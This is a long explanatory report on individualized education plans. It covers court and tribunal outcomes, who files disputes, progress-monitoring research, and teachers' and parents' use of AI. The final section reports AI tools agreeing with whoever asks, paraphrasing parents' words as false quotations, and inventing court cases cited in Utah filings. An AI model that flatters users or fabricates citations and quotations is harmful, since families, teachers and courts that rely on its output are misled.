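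More surprisingly, the courts seldom discuss progress. Only 13 percent of the decisions in Zirkel's 2023 study cited any indicator of it, such as grades, test scores or progress reports, although the standard requires a plan that aims at appropriate progress. Part of the reason is that a hearing officer has usually reviewed the facts already, and federal judges tend to defer to those findings. Judges also ask whether the plan was reasonable when the team wrote it. In Ruby's case, they would ask whether 70 words a minute was a sensible goal for a girl who had reached 55, regardless of what she later achieved.

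That explains why a judge might ignore Ruby's later scores, but her slow progress the year before should still matter a great deal. Hsin doubts that the filtering of facts is a full explanation and argues that the standard itself requires little more than a reasonable effort to fit the plan to the child. If Hsin is right, a district can win by showing it thought carefully about Ruby, even though she is barely learning to read.

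Most cases that reach a decision end with the hearing officer. Studies reviewed by GAO found that districts also win most hearings, even against parents with lawyers, and that parents without lawyers do worse. Lawyers probably help, but they also turn down weak cases, so the difference overstates what hiring one would do for Ruby's mother. National figures on hearings have the New York problem too, which is presumably why Zirkel and Holben, in *The Outcomes of Fully Adjudicated Impartial Hearings under the IDEA*, analyzed a representative sample of decisions with and without that state.

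### Why English parents nearly always win

In England the results are almost the reverse. The English counterpart of the IEP is the education, health and care plan, which the local council writes for children who need more help than schools normally provide. Families who disagree with the council can appeal to a specialist tribunal. In 2022–23 the tribunal decided about 8,000 appeals and ruled for the family in 98 percent of them, according to official statistics. Families registered about 21,000 appeals the following year, roughly 50 percent more than the year before.

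The American and English rates measure different things, so they can't show whether English councils make more mistakes than American districts, though they may well do so. The American figure of 80 or 88 percent describes courts reviewing a case that someone else has already decided. The English tribunal is the first to hear the case, and it makes its own decision without having to defer to the council's judgment. It can also consider evidence that did not exist when the council decided. If Ruby lived in Leeds, the tribunal could conclude that she needs five lessons a week with a trained teacher and order the council to write that into her plan, whereas an American judge would ask whether three lessons were a reasonable offer.

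English families also often ask for less. Many appeals challenge a council's refusal to assess a child, and the legal bar for an assessment is low. The council must assess any child who may have special educational needs and may need a plan. American families in federal court often ask for much more, such as repayment of private school fees. The English statistics also count partial wins as successes, so a mother who asked for five lessons and a new school but got only the lessons would be among the 98 percent.

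Cost also affects who appeals. The tribunal charges no fee, and many parents represent themselves. Each side normally pays its own costs, so a family that loses rarely has to pay the council's lawyers. But private experts are expensive, and wealthier parents can more easily afford them. The government's 2026 reforms could change the success rate, because changing who qualifies for a plan, or what the tribunal can order, would change which families appeal.

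### Which cases reach a decision

Settlements affect both countries' figures. In 1984 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein set out a simple account of why some disputes settle and others go to trial. Suppose that winning would be worth an amount J to the parent and would cost the district the same amount. The parent thinks the chance of winning is p, while the district thinks it is q. A hearing would cost them C and D respectively. The parent should accept any offer above pJ − C, and the district should be willing to pay up to qJ + D. They will fail to settle only if the parent's minimum is higher than the district's maximum, which means that

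p − q > (C + D) / J

Say that Ruby's extra lessons and trained teacher are worth $20,000 and that a hearing would cost each side $5,000. If her mother puts her chances of winning at 70 percent and the district puts them at 40 percent, the mother should accept anything over $9,000 and the district should pay up to $13,000, so they can settle. The right-hand side is 0.5, which means they would go to a hearing only if the mother's estimate were more than 50 percentage points above the district's. The example ignores the rule that a losing district may have to pay the parent's lawyer, which gives the district another reason to settle.

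When the law clearly favors one side, both sides usually expect a similar outcome, so they settle or the parent gives up. The cases that go to trial tend to be the uncertain ones. Priest and Klein therefore predicted that if both sides had similar information and equal amounts at stake, each would win about half of the trials, however strict or lenient the legal standard was.

The rate at which families win is far from half in both countries. Incentives may explain why, though this is an inference. An American district that loses may have to pay the family's legal fees, and other parents may cite the ruling, so it has good reason to settle the cases it expects to lose. An English council has less reason to give in early because it usually pays no such fees, the tribunal's decisions do not bind later cases, and the council can delay spending until an appeal ends.

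These differences could produce very different win rates from the same disputes. Suppose the family is right in 60 of 100 disputes, and the judge always decides correctly.

| | A district that settles when it is wrong | A district that fights when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which the family is right | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, settled in the family's favor | 55 | 10 |
| Disputes in which the family is wrong | 40 | 40 |
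| Of these, dropped by the family | 20 | 38 |
| Cases the judge decides | 25 | 52 |
| Cases the family wins | 5 | 50 |
| Family's win rate | 20% | 96% |

Families are right equally often in both columns, but they win 20 percent of decided cases in one and 96 percent in the other. These numbers are invented, but the effect could be large in the United States because few complaints are ever decided. According to Bateman, about 74 percent of due process complaints outside New York in 2024–25 were withdrawn, dismissed or resolved without a hearing. Hearing officers fully decided fewer than 9 percent, and the rest were presumably still open. Some families who settled or withdrew probably won nearly everything they asked for and others probably ran out of money, but nobody collects national data on whether they got what their children needed.

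### Families who never file

To find out who brings disputes, GAO compared the richest and poorest districts in Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania, using records from 2017–18. It classed a district as "very high-income" if no more than 10 percent of students qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, and as "very low-income" if at least 90 percent did. The rates per 10,000 students below are calculated from GAO's counts.

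| | Very high-income districts | Very low-income districts |
|---|---|---|
| Districts with a mediation request | 129 of 275 (47%) | 39 of 368 (11%) |
| Districts with a due process complaint | 156 of 275 (57%) | 46 of 368 (13%) |
| Districts with a state complaint | 75 of 275 (27%) | 31 of 368 (8%) |
| Mediation requests per 10,000 students in special education | 35 | 13 |
| Due process complaints per 10,000 | 44 | 34 |
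| State complaints per 10,000 | 12 | 12 |
| State reports that found a violation | 53% | 85% |

The top three rows exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the poor districts were smaller and so less likely to have even one dispute. The rates per student adjust for this and show a large gap in mediation and a smaller one in due process complaints. But Pennsylvania accounts for 290 of the 320 due process complaints from poor districts. In the other four states, families in the richest districts filed about 48 complaints per 10,000 students, compared with about nine in the poorest.

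The gap disappears for state complaints, and leaving out Massachusetts, where poor districts had an unusually high rate, makes little difference. State complaints are free, so this fits the idea that cost is a major obstacle. More recent figures from Pennsylvania also fit. Of the 900 hearing requests there in 2024–25, families filed only 112 without a lawyer (Conrad, 2026, *Legal Update for Special Education Law March 2026*).

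Families in poor and rich districts can complain at equal rates without being equally able to complain. States found violations in 85 percent of their reports on the poorest districts and 53 percent of those on the richest. Poor districts may break the law more often, in which case we would expect more complaints from their families. Or families there may complain only about the most obvious violations. Under either explanation, some children in poor districts are probably missing services without anyone reporting it. The percentages come from fewer than 100 reports in each group, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

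Districts where at least 90 percent of students were Black or Hispanic were less likely to have any disputes than districts where no more than 10 percent were, but they generally had more disputes per student. States found violations in 77 percent of the reports they issued on the first group of districts and 58 percent of those on the second. GAO had no information about individual families, so it could not tell whether Black and Hispanic parents were more or less likely to file. Its findings cover only five states.

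People who work with parents told GAO about obstacles besides money. Some parents could not get time off work, and many found the official notice of their rights hard to understand. Others feared retaliation. The interviewees knew of cases in which they believed a school had called child protective services because a parent had filed a dispute. Parents without legal immigration status worried about attracting officials' attention. In small towns, a parent might have to face the principal at church or in the grocery store. An association of school superintendents said such places have few formal disputes because people who know each other settle their differences informally. Both explanations are probably true of some towns, but it is impossible to tell from the number of complaints which one applies.

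### What this says about ordinary plans

State complaints, mediation requests and due process complaints totaled about 48,500 in 2024–25. Even if each had concerned a different child, they would cover only six in every thousand children with an IEP. The real share is lower because families often use more than one procedure. Outside New York, hearing officers decided roughly 1,200 cases. Zirkel's 58 federal rulings cover a tiny fraction of the millions of plans schools wrote over the same period.

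A high win rate for districts therefore doesn't show that most plans are good. Nor does the 59 percent of state reports with violations show that most plans break the law, because people usually complain when they think something has gone wrong. Families in contested cases also differ from other families because they knew enough to object and had the time or money to do it.

Districts' win rate can stay the same while plans improve. If districts began setting higher goals after *Endrew F.* and settling more readily with parents who asked for them, the weakest plans would never reach a judge, and districts might still win 80 percent of the cases that judges decided. Moran acknowledged that the decision could be having an unseen effect of this kind, according to Disability Scoop. It could equally be having none, and the court figures would look the same.

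Evidence about ordinary plans has to come from a sample that wasn't chosen because of disputes. The Virginia auditors who found academic or functional goals missing from half of the plans they reviewed came closer to such a sample than any study of court rulings. A state could go further by drawing 200 plans at random each year and investigating each one as if someone had filed a complaint about it. If half had violations, the margin of error would be about plus or minus seven percentage points. The investigators would also have to visit classrooms and talk to the children, because a school can skip two lessons a week even when the plan is complete on paper.

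## Are goals changed when they do not work?

Ruby started the year reading 40 words a minute. Her plan set a goal of 90, but she had reached only 55 by the end of the year. Her teacher could have predicted this by Thanksgiving. Steady progress toward the goal would have put Ruby at about 57 words a minute after 12 weeks, but at her actual pace she was reading about 45. IDEA requires schools to check progress toward goals, but a school can complete every required check on time without changing anything in response.

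### What the law schedules

The school must report on the child's progress at the times stated in the plan, often when report cards go out. The team must review the plan at least once a year and revise it if the child is not making the expected progress. The school must also re-evaluate the child at least every three years, unless the parents and the school agree that this is unnecessary.

OSPI (2024), Washington State's education agency, calls measurement essential to knowing whether a child is benefiting at all. Idaho State Department of Education (2022) says a team must revisit the plan if a child doesn't make the expected progress. But federal rules don't specify how often a teacher must measure a skill, or how far behind a child can fall before the plan must change. So Ruby's school could send home four reports of "some progress", hold its yearly meeting and set a lower target.

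The law does not promise that a child will progress. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Endrew F. ex rel. Joseph F. v. Douglas County School Dist. RE-1* (2017), "No law could do that." Judges also seldom look at progress data, so the pressure to change a failing goal has to come mostly from the people who see the child every week.

### Measuring every week

Progress monitoring means measuring a skill briefly and often, then comparing the results with the rate of growth the goal requires. The most studied version is curriculum-based measurement, which Stanley Deno and his colleagues developed at the University of Minnesota. In reading, the child reads a passage aloud for one minute while the teacher counts the correct words. The passages differ, but all are at about the level the child should reach by the end of the year, so the teacher can compare a score from October with one from March. Teachers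 can't compare scores this way when each test covers a separate skill, such as short vowels one month and silent "e" the next.

Suppose Malik, a second grader, reads 20 words a minute in September and his goal is 56 after 36 weeks. He needs to gain (56 − 20) / 36, or one word a week. His teacher draws a line on a graph from 20 to 56 and adds a score each week:

| Week | Goal line | Malik's score |
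|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 |
| 3 | 23 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 |
| 6 | 26 | 23 |
| 7 | 27 | 26 |
| 8 | 28 | 25 |

The IRIS Center's *Make Data-Based Instructional Decisions* explains the usual rule for reading such a graph. The teacher waits for at least six scores and three weeks of teaching, then looks at the latest four. If all four are below the line, as Malik's are, the teacher tries a different way of teaching. If all four are above it, the teacher raises the goal. If they fall on both sides, the teacher keeps going and collects more scores.

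When eight scores have produced no clear run, the teacher compares the child's trend with the goal line instead. To estimate the trend quickly, the teacher can take the middle score of the first three weeks and the middle score of the last three. Malik's middle scores are 22, placed at week 2, and 25, placed at week 7, a gain of three words in five weeks, or 0.6 words a week. At that rate he would be reading about 42 words a minute in week 36, well short of 56, so by this method, too, his teaching should change.

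Neither method calls for lowering the goal. After a bad year, Ruby's school proposed lowering hers from 90 words a minute to 70. Under either method, her teacher would have had to change the lessons, probably several times, before anyone discussed a lower goal.

### Does measuring help children learn?

Fuchs, Deno and Mirkin (1984), in *The Effects of Frequent Curriculum-Based Measurement and Evaluation on Pedagogy, Student Achievement*, randomly divided 39 special education teachers in New York City into two groups. Each teacher chose three or four students. For 18 weeks, teachers in one group tested their students' reading at least twice a week, graphed the scores, and had to change their teaching whenever seven to ten scores showed too little improvement. Teachers in the other group set and checked goals as they liked, mostly with homemade tests, workbooks and informal observation. Trainers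 met with every teacher weekly, but taught the second group other topics, such as classroom management.

Students in the first group went from an average of 42 words a minute to 70. Students in the second group began at 52 and finished at 51. The first group also did better on tests of decoding and comprehension, which the teachers had not been practicing with them each week.

The second group's lack of any growth is a little suspicious, since even mediocre teaching usually produces some improvement in 18 weeks. The teachers were volunteers who picked their students after being sorted into groups, and the groups had different mixes of disabilities. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, though the results on three different reading measures were in the same direction.

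Teachers who did not measure systematically were more likely to say that their students would reach their goals, or to be unsure, although their students were learning less. Teachers who had the graphs more often said that their students would fall short. A teacher who relies on impressions may never notice that a goal needs attention, and will write an encouraging progress report in good faith.

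Later experiments tested which part of the procedure mattered. Reading Rockets' *What Is Scientifically-Based Research on Progress Monitoring?* reprints a 2003 review of them by Lynn Fuchs and Douglas Fuchs, who ran many of the experiments. In one experiment, 29 teachers worked with 53 students for 15 weeks. Students whose teachers measured their reading but did not have to act on the scores did 0.36 standard deviations better than students without monitoring, a difference that could have been due to chance. When teachers also had to change a program that wasn't working, the advantage was 0.72 standard deviations, which was statistically significant.

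Another experiment, in mathematics, tested the rule about raising goals. Teachers who had to raise a goal when a student outpaced it did so for 15 of 30 students. Teachers who measured just as often but had no such rule raised the goal for one student in 30. The experiment assigned teachers to the two groups at random, so about as many students in the second group had probably outgrown their goals without their teachers raising them. The students whose teachers had to raise goals gained half a standard deviation more on standardized tests.

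One complaint about measurable goals is that they protect schools that aim low. An easy goal is a problem mainly if it stays in place after the child has passed it, and a simple rule can prevent that by requiring a harder goal at that point. Goal attainment scaling records a better-than-expected result as +1 or +2, but it doesn't require anyone to expect more of the child next month.

Teachers did even better when they also got advice on what to change. In three more experiments, some teachers received the graph along with a breakdown of which skills each student had and had not mastered. Their lesson plans became more varied and better suited to each student's needs, and their students did between 0.65 and 1.23 standard deviations better.

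### Smaller effects in later research

Lynn Fuchs and Douglas Fuchs combined 21 controlled studies in 1986 and found an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations. Newer estimates are about half as large. A meta-analysis of 14 studies of the whole cycle of measuring, diagnosing and adapting, which researchers now call "data-based individualization", found an average effect of 0.37. Shanahan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Ongoing Teacher Support for Data-Based Individualization*, found 26 studies in which teachers had continuing help with it. In the 22 that measured students' achievement, the average effect was 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.42).

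An effect of 0.31 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and an effect of 0.70 to about the 76th. The older figure, 0.70, may be too high because the people who developed the method ran many of the early studies. The comparison classes may also have improved as more schools began testing all their students regularly. For a school deciding today, the newer figure of 0.31 is the safer guide, and a gain of that size is still worthwhile for a child who is far behind.

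The same meta-analysis found a much larger effect (0.86) on teacher outcomes, such as knowledge of the method and how faithfully they carried it out, than on students' reading. The effects looked larger when the support focused on changing instruction or included solving problems together. This pattern was only descriptive, but it fits the COMPASS results on coaching.

### When a bad week looks like a failing plan

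Malik's scores above are tidier than most. A child's score also depends on the passage, how well the child slept and whether someone was shouting in the hallway. These can easily change a score by more than a week's growth would.

Even a child who is exactly on track will sometimes appear to be failing. If Malik's true level followed the line and each score were equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that four particular scores would all be low is 1 in 16. But a teacher who checks after every new test would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one run of four low scores by week 15, and about a 71 percent chance by week 36.

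The trend takes time to become clear, too. If scores typically miss the child's true level by σ words, and the teacher fits a line to n weekly scores, the standard error of the growth rate, or the typical size of its error, is

σ / √[n(n² − 1) / 12]

If a child's weekly test scores vary around their trend with a standard deviation of five words, the standard error of the estimated gain is about 0.8 words a week after eight tests and 0.2 after 18. So after eight weeks, a teacher could not tell a child gaining 0.6 words a week from one gaining the required 1.0. After 18 weeks the difference would be fairly clear, but half the school year would be over.

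Simulations confirm the problem. In *Decision-Making Accuracy of CBM Progress-Monitoring Data*, Hintze, Wells and colleagues (2018) generated 20,000 sets of scores for imaginary students who were all improving by two words a week. With tests of typical reliability, the four-point rule wrongly classed an unacceptably high share of them as not responding to teaching. Van Norman and Christ studied a quicker three-point rule for deciding whether to change the teaching, raise the goal or carry on. Its recommendation was less accurate than chance in most of the situations they examined.

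Real students' scores are no easier to interpret. In *Decision Rules for Progress Monitoring in Reading*, Parker, Van Norman and Nelson used data from more than 4,500 second and third graders in a reading program. Rules based on the trend or on the middle of the recent scores took 18 weeks to become acceptably good at identifying students who would miss the spring target.

One reason such inaccurate rules can still help is that the 1984 teachers waited for seven to ten scores, which filters out some of the noise. Another may be that a false alarm often does little harm. If a teacher gives Malik more practice with long words because of four unlucky scores, he probably loses nothing, but moving him to a separate classroom on the same evidence could harm him. A sensible team would make easily reversible changes early and wait for more evidence before making others. Shanahan on Literacy's *We're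 Getting Odd Reading Results from Our Progress Monitoring Tests* advises a teacher to ask the publisher for the test's standard error and to check a surprising drop against other tests.

The starting score should be checked too, because the whole goal line depends on it. Christ, Silberglitt and colleagues note that the line also assumes steady growth. Suppose a school's software has no starting score for a third grader, so it enters zero and adds 1.4 words a minute for each week of the school year. The goal would be about 52 words a minute, when third graders should reach 131. A child who already reads 60 would be above the line every week, so her graph would look excellent even if she made no progress.

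### The same goal, year after year

Goals can stay at the same level for years. Kurth and Mastergeorge (2010), in *Individual Education Plan Goals and Services for Adolescents With Autism*, read every plan written since kindergarten for 15 autistic students in Northern California. One seventh grader had a reading goal taken from the same first-grade standard every year from third through seventh grade. The students were 12 to 16 years old, but none had an academic goal from above the fourth-grade standards.

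Wrightslaw's *Is It Legal to Give a Child the Same IEP Every Year* quotes a parent whose son had the same goal in every plan for four years, "Evan will improve his reading skills," which is too vague to ever be finished.

The outcome was no better in a Wisconsin case where the goals had numerical targets. *Federal Court Finds Wisconsin School District Denied FAPE*, a summary by the law firm Boardman Clark, reports that a high school student's goals for 2017–18 were very similar to those he had missed the year before. Staff testified that he was not close to meeting them after his second year. The district had not sent the quarterly progress reports, and it had cut his speech and language services. The court attributed his lack of progress to the district's failure to carry out the plan and ordered it to repay private school tuition.

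These cases can't show how often teams repeat goals, since two of them came to light because something had gone wrong, and Kurth and Mastergeorge's sample is small. Repeating a goal is not always a mistake, because a child who has learned half of a difficult skill may need another year for the rest. Repeating both the goal and the teaching is much harder to defend, because the team then has a year's evidence that the combination does not work.

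Small edits can also hide the repetition of goals. Before Endrew F.'s case reached the Supreme Court, a federal judge conceded that his old plans "did not reveal immense educational growth" but took the yearly changes to his objectives as a sign of at least minimal progress. At the private school where he later did well, staff wrote a plan for the behaviors that kept him from learning, such as climbing over furniture, and made his academic goals more demanding. His old school had kept adjusting his objectives, but the larger problem was how it handled his behavior.

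### Data that nobody uses

Fry, Toste and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of CBM Content in Practitioner-Focused Journals*, note that many educators who regularly collect curriculum-based measurement (CBM) data do not use it to make decisions about teaching. Training may be part of the reason. An earlier review that they set out to repeat found that only 12 to 14 percent of the content in professional development materials was about making decisions with the data. A teacher could finish such training knowing how to give the test and graph the scores, but with little idea of what to do when the scores do not improve.

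The Canary Collective's *IEP Goals*, a 2026 blog post from British Columbia, explains that schools there generally don't have to report formally on a student's individual goals if the student is working toward the ordinary grade-level standards. A new teacher in September may have to guess whether last year's goals worked. American parents are entitled to progress reports, but a report that says "progressing" without a score leaves them largely guessing too.

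### Services that never arrive

When the line on a student's graph stays flat, school staff usually question the teaching, but someone first has to check whether the teaching took place. PROGRESS Center's *Building Blocks of Progress*, a training session for school staff, describes a plan's result as its quality multiplied by its delivery, so if either is zero, the result is zero.

For *Parent Perspectives on Special Education Services*, Zagona, Miller and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 parents and guardians in two states and analyzed what 17 of them said. Their children were between 6 and 20 and had autism or an intellectual disability. Some described teachers who adapted lessons well and trained their assistants. Others described plans that staff had barely looked at. One teacher admitted in the third week of October, two months after school began, that she had not looked at the child's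 plan. A principal told another parent that her son had been watching movies since August. A third child had gone nine weeks without the listening system that the plan required.

A middle school teacher worked on one boy's goals once in nine weeks and told his mother that she had too many other students. Parents in the study also blamed a lack of training, tight budgets and their own not knowing what to ask for. Their accounts show how a plan can fail without anyone making a bad decision about its goals. The researchers recruited the parents mainly through support groups and did not interview the schools, so the study can't establish how common these failures are.

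Undelivered services can also lead a team to the wrong conclusion. One parent said that her child's school would not carry out the behavior support in his plan, despite its own counselor's efforts. She eventually agreed to send him to a school for children with behavior disorders. Someone reading his records might conclude that support in an ordinary school had failed him, when by her account he had never received it.

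If Malik's plan promises five lessons a week and he gets two, his scores only show how he does with two. Under the four-point rule, his teacher would try a new method, which he would also get only twice a week. The State of Oregon's *Utilizing Progress Monitoring Data to Make Decisions for Individualized COVID-19 Recovery Services* partly guards against this by telling teams to look for the root cause before they change the teaching. A log of lessons kept next to the graph would often be enough to find it.

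### When the goal itself is wrong

When results are disappointing, a team can change its methods, as Malik's teacher should, change the target, or decide that the child should work toward something else. The measurement rules cover only the first two responses. *Interventions for children and adolescents with specific learning disability and co-occurring disorders* describes the standard cycle, in which the teacher keeps adapting the teaching until the student reaches or exceeds the goal. This cycle doesn't require anyone to ask whether the goal was worth pursuing.

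This rarely matters for reading, because nearly everyone agrees that Malik should learn to read. It matters more for Leo's goal of approaching classmates at recess. If he approaches them less often than planned for four weeks in a row, the rule calls for better lessons in joining games, even if he is happy by himself. If he approaches them more often than planned, the rule calls for a higher goal, even if the other children turn him down every time.

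The Canary Collective describes a related mistake, in which a child who cannot cope in an overwhelming classroom may get a goal for self-regulation when the obvious remedy is a quieter room. The child's scores might improve as they learn to put up with the noise. The team would then count the goal as a success and have no reason to reduce the noise.

A goal's own scores cannot show that it is the wrong goal, so the team needs other evidence. The three-year re-evaluation is a natural time to look for it, since the school has to ask again what the child needs, but by then the child may have spent years working on the wrong goal. The team could also look for this evidence at the yearly review if it considered the wish behind the goal and the child's own view before looking at the graph of scores.

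If goals are easy to abandon, a school could drop them to hide its own failures. A.D.'s team, for example, dropped her mathematics goals while she was still struggling with the subject. A team can check for this by asking whether it would still drop the goal if the child were meeting it. If Leo turns out to prefer his own company, his team should drop the recess goal however well he is doing. Nobody would have dropped A.D.'s mathematics goals if she had been learning mathematics, so she needed different teaching.

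## What changes when AI drafts the plan or the complaint?

Weekly tests and lesson logs take time that many special education teachers don't have. Elizabeth Bettini, a researcher at Boston University, found that these teachers work about 10 hours a week outside the school day, mostly on paperwork and case management. Many now use AI for some of the writing, as Blad (2025) reports in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*.

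The best figures come from a summer 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights. Fifty-seven percent of special education teachers said they had used AI during the past school year to help develop IEPs or Section 504 plans, up from 39 percent a year earlier. A Section 504 plan lists accommodations under a disability discrimination law. Fifteen percent said they had used AI to write whole plans, up from 8 percent. About three in ten used it to find trends in a student's progress, and similar shares used it to summarize plans or choose accommodations.

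These are shares of teachers rather than plans, so a teacher who once asked ChatGPT to reword a goal counts as much as one who uses it for every child. CDT surveyed 275 special education teachers, so the margin of error would be about six percentage points even if they were a random sample. The survey covered teachers of grades 6 to 12, so it left out teachers of children as young as Leo and Ruby. Michigan Public (2026) and Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) still used the 57 percent figure in May 2026, though the true share is probably higher by now.

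Teachers who draft plans without AI often reuse existing material instead of starting from scratch. Many schools already had software with menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, a special education researcher at the University of Central Florida, is reviewing 1,100 plans from before ChatGPT, and she can often tell that the same teacher wrote several of them because the language and objectives repeat.

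### Better goals on paper

In *Chatting with GPT*, Rakap (2024) randomly assigned 22 new special education teachers to write goals, with or without ChatGPT, for five autistic children. The ChatGPT group's goals scored significantly higher on a standard rating form that covers such things as whether a goal is measurable and useful in daily life. They also addressed more of the children's strengths and needs and took significantly less time to write. Teachers benefited whether or not they had earlier training in writing IEPs.

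Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, ran a similar experiment with 30 preschool teachers. All of them received written advice on goals, and the ChatGPT group also received a handout on using the program. The ChatGPT group's goals again scored higher. A larger share of its goals concerned communication, social skills, movement and the senses, or self-care, while a larger share of the other group's goals concerned behavior and early academic skills. A teacher in a hurry may forget self-care, so the wider spread could be an improvement. It could also mean ChatGPT suggests the same list of areas for every autistic child.

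Experienced teachers seem to gain less. Waterfield, Coleman and colleagues compared goals that teachers wrote alone with goals they wrote with ChatGPT's help, and found no statistically significant difference in quality. According to Blad, experienced special educators rated the goals on criteria such as whether teachers in different classes could use them. A 2026 research review in the *Special Educator e-Journal* of NASET, an association of special education teachers, takes this to mean that AI does not lower experienced teachers' standards. That goes a little too far, because a study can miss a difference that exists.

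All three studies measured the goals, the time they took to write or the teachers' opinions, not what any child went on to learn. High ratings are also weak evidence that a goal fits the child. If Leo's teacher tells ChatGPT that Leo is nine, is autistic and has no friends, it could easily produce a goal about joining games, with a date, conditions, a behavior and a criterion. The goal might get an excellent score, but it would suit thousands of other boys, and it would be wrong for Leo if he stays away from the other children because the playground is too loud.

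Researchers could test whether an AI's goals fit the child by changing only one piece of information, much as they did when they tested facilitated communication. For example, they could give the AI two versions of a child's file that differ only in why he has no friends, and ask it to write a goal from each. If both goals were about joining games, the AI would be basing them on the diagnosis rather than on the child. Teachers should take the same test, because some of them might do no better.

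The experiments used early versions of ChatGPT, and current models would probably write better goals. But no model can take account of the playground noise unless someone has noticed how Leo reacts to it and written that down.

### From an interview to a set of goals

Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, describe a system from Taiwan that drafts goals from the transcript of a parent-teacher interview. It picks out the parent's concerns, with a quotation for each, then writes a yearly goal and breaks it into two or three semester goals. It runs offline on one consumer graphics card, so the transcript need not leave the school.

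OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the interviews, and no real family took part in the research. GPT-5.5 drafted goals for 25 of the interviews, and two special education teachers corrected the drafts. Chen and Ou trained their system on 15 of the corrected cases and 567 more examples generated from those 15, and tested it on the other 10.

Chen and Ou scored each system by how close its text was in meaning to the teachers' corrected version, where 1 means identical text. Their own system scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for four larger cloud models. The cloud models had seen none of the corrected cases, so the gap may partly reflect style. They left expert ratings of the goals' quality to later work.

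The quotations matter more to parents than the overall score. Only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript word for word, compared with 88 percent for the best version of the Taiwanese system and 95 percent for a model from DeepSeek. The instructions called for the parent's own words but did not require an exact copy, and some mismatches were only in punctuation. Still, a plan could attribute to Leo's father a tidier wish than the one he expressed.

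The two teachers who corrected GPT-5.5's drafts left 64 percent of the entries unchanged. They spent less than three minutes on each case, compared with an estimated 30 minutes without a draft. In all 25 cases, they agreed on the child's main area of need and on how many concerns the parent had. But when they had rated how realistic the interviews sounded, without a draft to guide them, they gave the same score only 65 percent of the time.

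These were different tasks, and a parent's main concern may be easy to identify. But both teachers began with the same AI draft, which may have settled some questions before either teacher considered them. If so, having a second person check an AI draft is less of a safeguard than it seems. Chen and Ou could test this by giving one teacher the draft and the other a blank form.

### What parents can do with AI

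Parents can also use AI to prepare for meetings. CADRE's *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy In Special Education* (2026) recommends asking it to explain legal terms, organize worries into a short list, and suggest questions to ask. Ruby's mother could ask it what to say when a school lowers a reading goal after a bad year. Parents who don't speak much English can use it to translate short messages, though CADRE advises them to confirm the meaning with a bilingual person they trust.

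CADRE also tells parents not to paste the child's plan or evaluations into an AI program, because the company that runs it may store them and use them for training. This advice protects privacy but puts parents at a disadvantage. A teacher whose district has vetted an AI program may be able to use it with the child's records, while a parent who follows the guide can give the AI only a general description.

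CADRE also warns that AI tends to agree with the person using it. If Ruby's mother asks whether her daughter needs five lessons a week, it may well say yes, and it could say yes just as confidently to a school administrator who asks whether three would be enough.

The guide urges parents to consider a phone call or a meeting before filing a complaint, and not to let AI decide whether to file. This advice suits many disputes, but a parent has only a year to file a state complaint, and friendly meetings that lead nowhere can use up that time.

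### Is AI behind the rise in complaints?

Some officials suspect that AI is helping to draft complaints. State agencies have told CADRE about complaints with hundreds of pages attached, mistaken accounts of IDEA and citations to invented cases, according to K-12 Dive. Districts have called James Basham, a professor of special education at the University of Kansas, about complaints they believed AI had helped write. Some parents had left their prompts in the text.

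K-12 Dive calls the evidence more anecdotal than empirical, and Basham has not studied the question formally. Callie Oettinger, a Virginia parent who runs a website that tracks complaints, doubts that AI explains the increase. She points to children who missed support during the pandemic and whose disabilities schools are only now addressing.

AI could be one reason state complaints have risen much faster than due process complaints. Writing is most of the work in a state complaint, while a due process case usually needs a lawyer. But the cuts at the federal Office for Civil Rights could produce the same pattern.

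States could learn more by asking on the complaint form whether the person used AI, then comparing how often investigators find violations in AI-assisted complaints and in others. If the rates were similar, AI would mostly be helping families report real problems. A complaint can misstate the law and still correctly report that the school skipped Ruby's lessons.

### Invented cases in Utah

In *Wilkes v. Canyons School District*, the family's lawyers were responsible for the AI errors. H.W., an autistic boy in Utah, had an IEP from kindergarten. At the end of fifth grade, the district decided he no longer qualified and gave him a Section 504 plan instead. His parents said the district had made up its mind before the meeting. He was soon failing classes and refusing to go to school, and a year later the district found him eligible again. His parents lost a due process hearing and went to federal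 court.

The plaintiffs in *Wilkes v. Canyons School District* (2026) wanted the court to consider what had happened since third grade, but IDEA generally allows claims only for the previous two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, their 91-page complaint cited three nonexistent cases about that limit and misstated the decision in a real case. Their lawyers called the misstatement a clerical error. They added that their team consisted of two solo practitioners, an intern and a new paralegal, and could not afford the legal databases that large firms use.

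On May 14, 2026, the court limited the IDEA claim to the two-year period and ordered the parents' attorney to pay the district $7,000 for its legal expenses, according to Zirkel's legal alert for NASET. The parents did not have to pay, but they could no longer pursue their IDEA claims about third and fourth grade. Those claims might have failed even with real citations, because the hearing officer had already found too little evidence for an exception to the two-year limit.

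The attorney had been in trouble before over another family's brief. That brief, filed in federal court in Utah in *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), contained two invented cases and an invented quotation. The lawyers had already repaid the district $1,525.50 when the judge ordered them in March to take two courses on AI ethics and professional responsibility.

A parent without a lawyer is even less likely to have access to a legal database, or to know that AI can invent a case. But a state complaint doesn't need to cite cases. Ruby's mother would do better to list the lessons in Ruby's plan and the lessons Ruby received, since she can check both herself.

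### What states ask of schools

According to Blad, 33 states had guidance on AI in schools in late 2025, most of it about students' use, and only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to adopt AI policies. Georgia's January 2025 guidance tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs. It warns that a parent might see an AI-written goal as disconnected from the child's needs. But in CDT's survey, 64 percent of parents whose child had an IEP or Section 504 plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in developing one.

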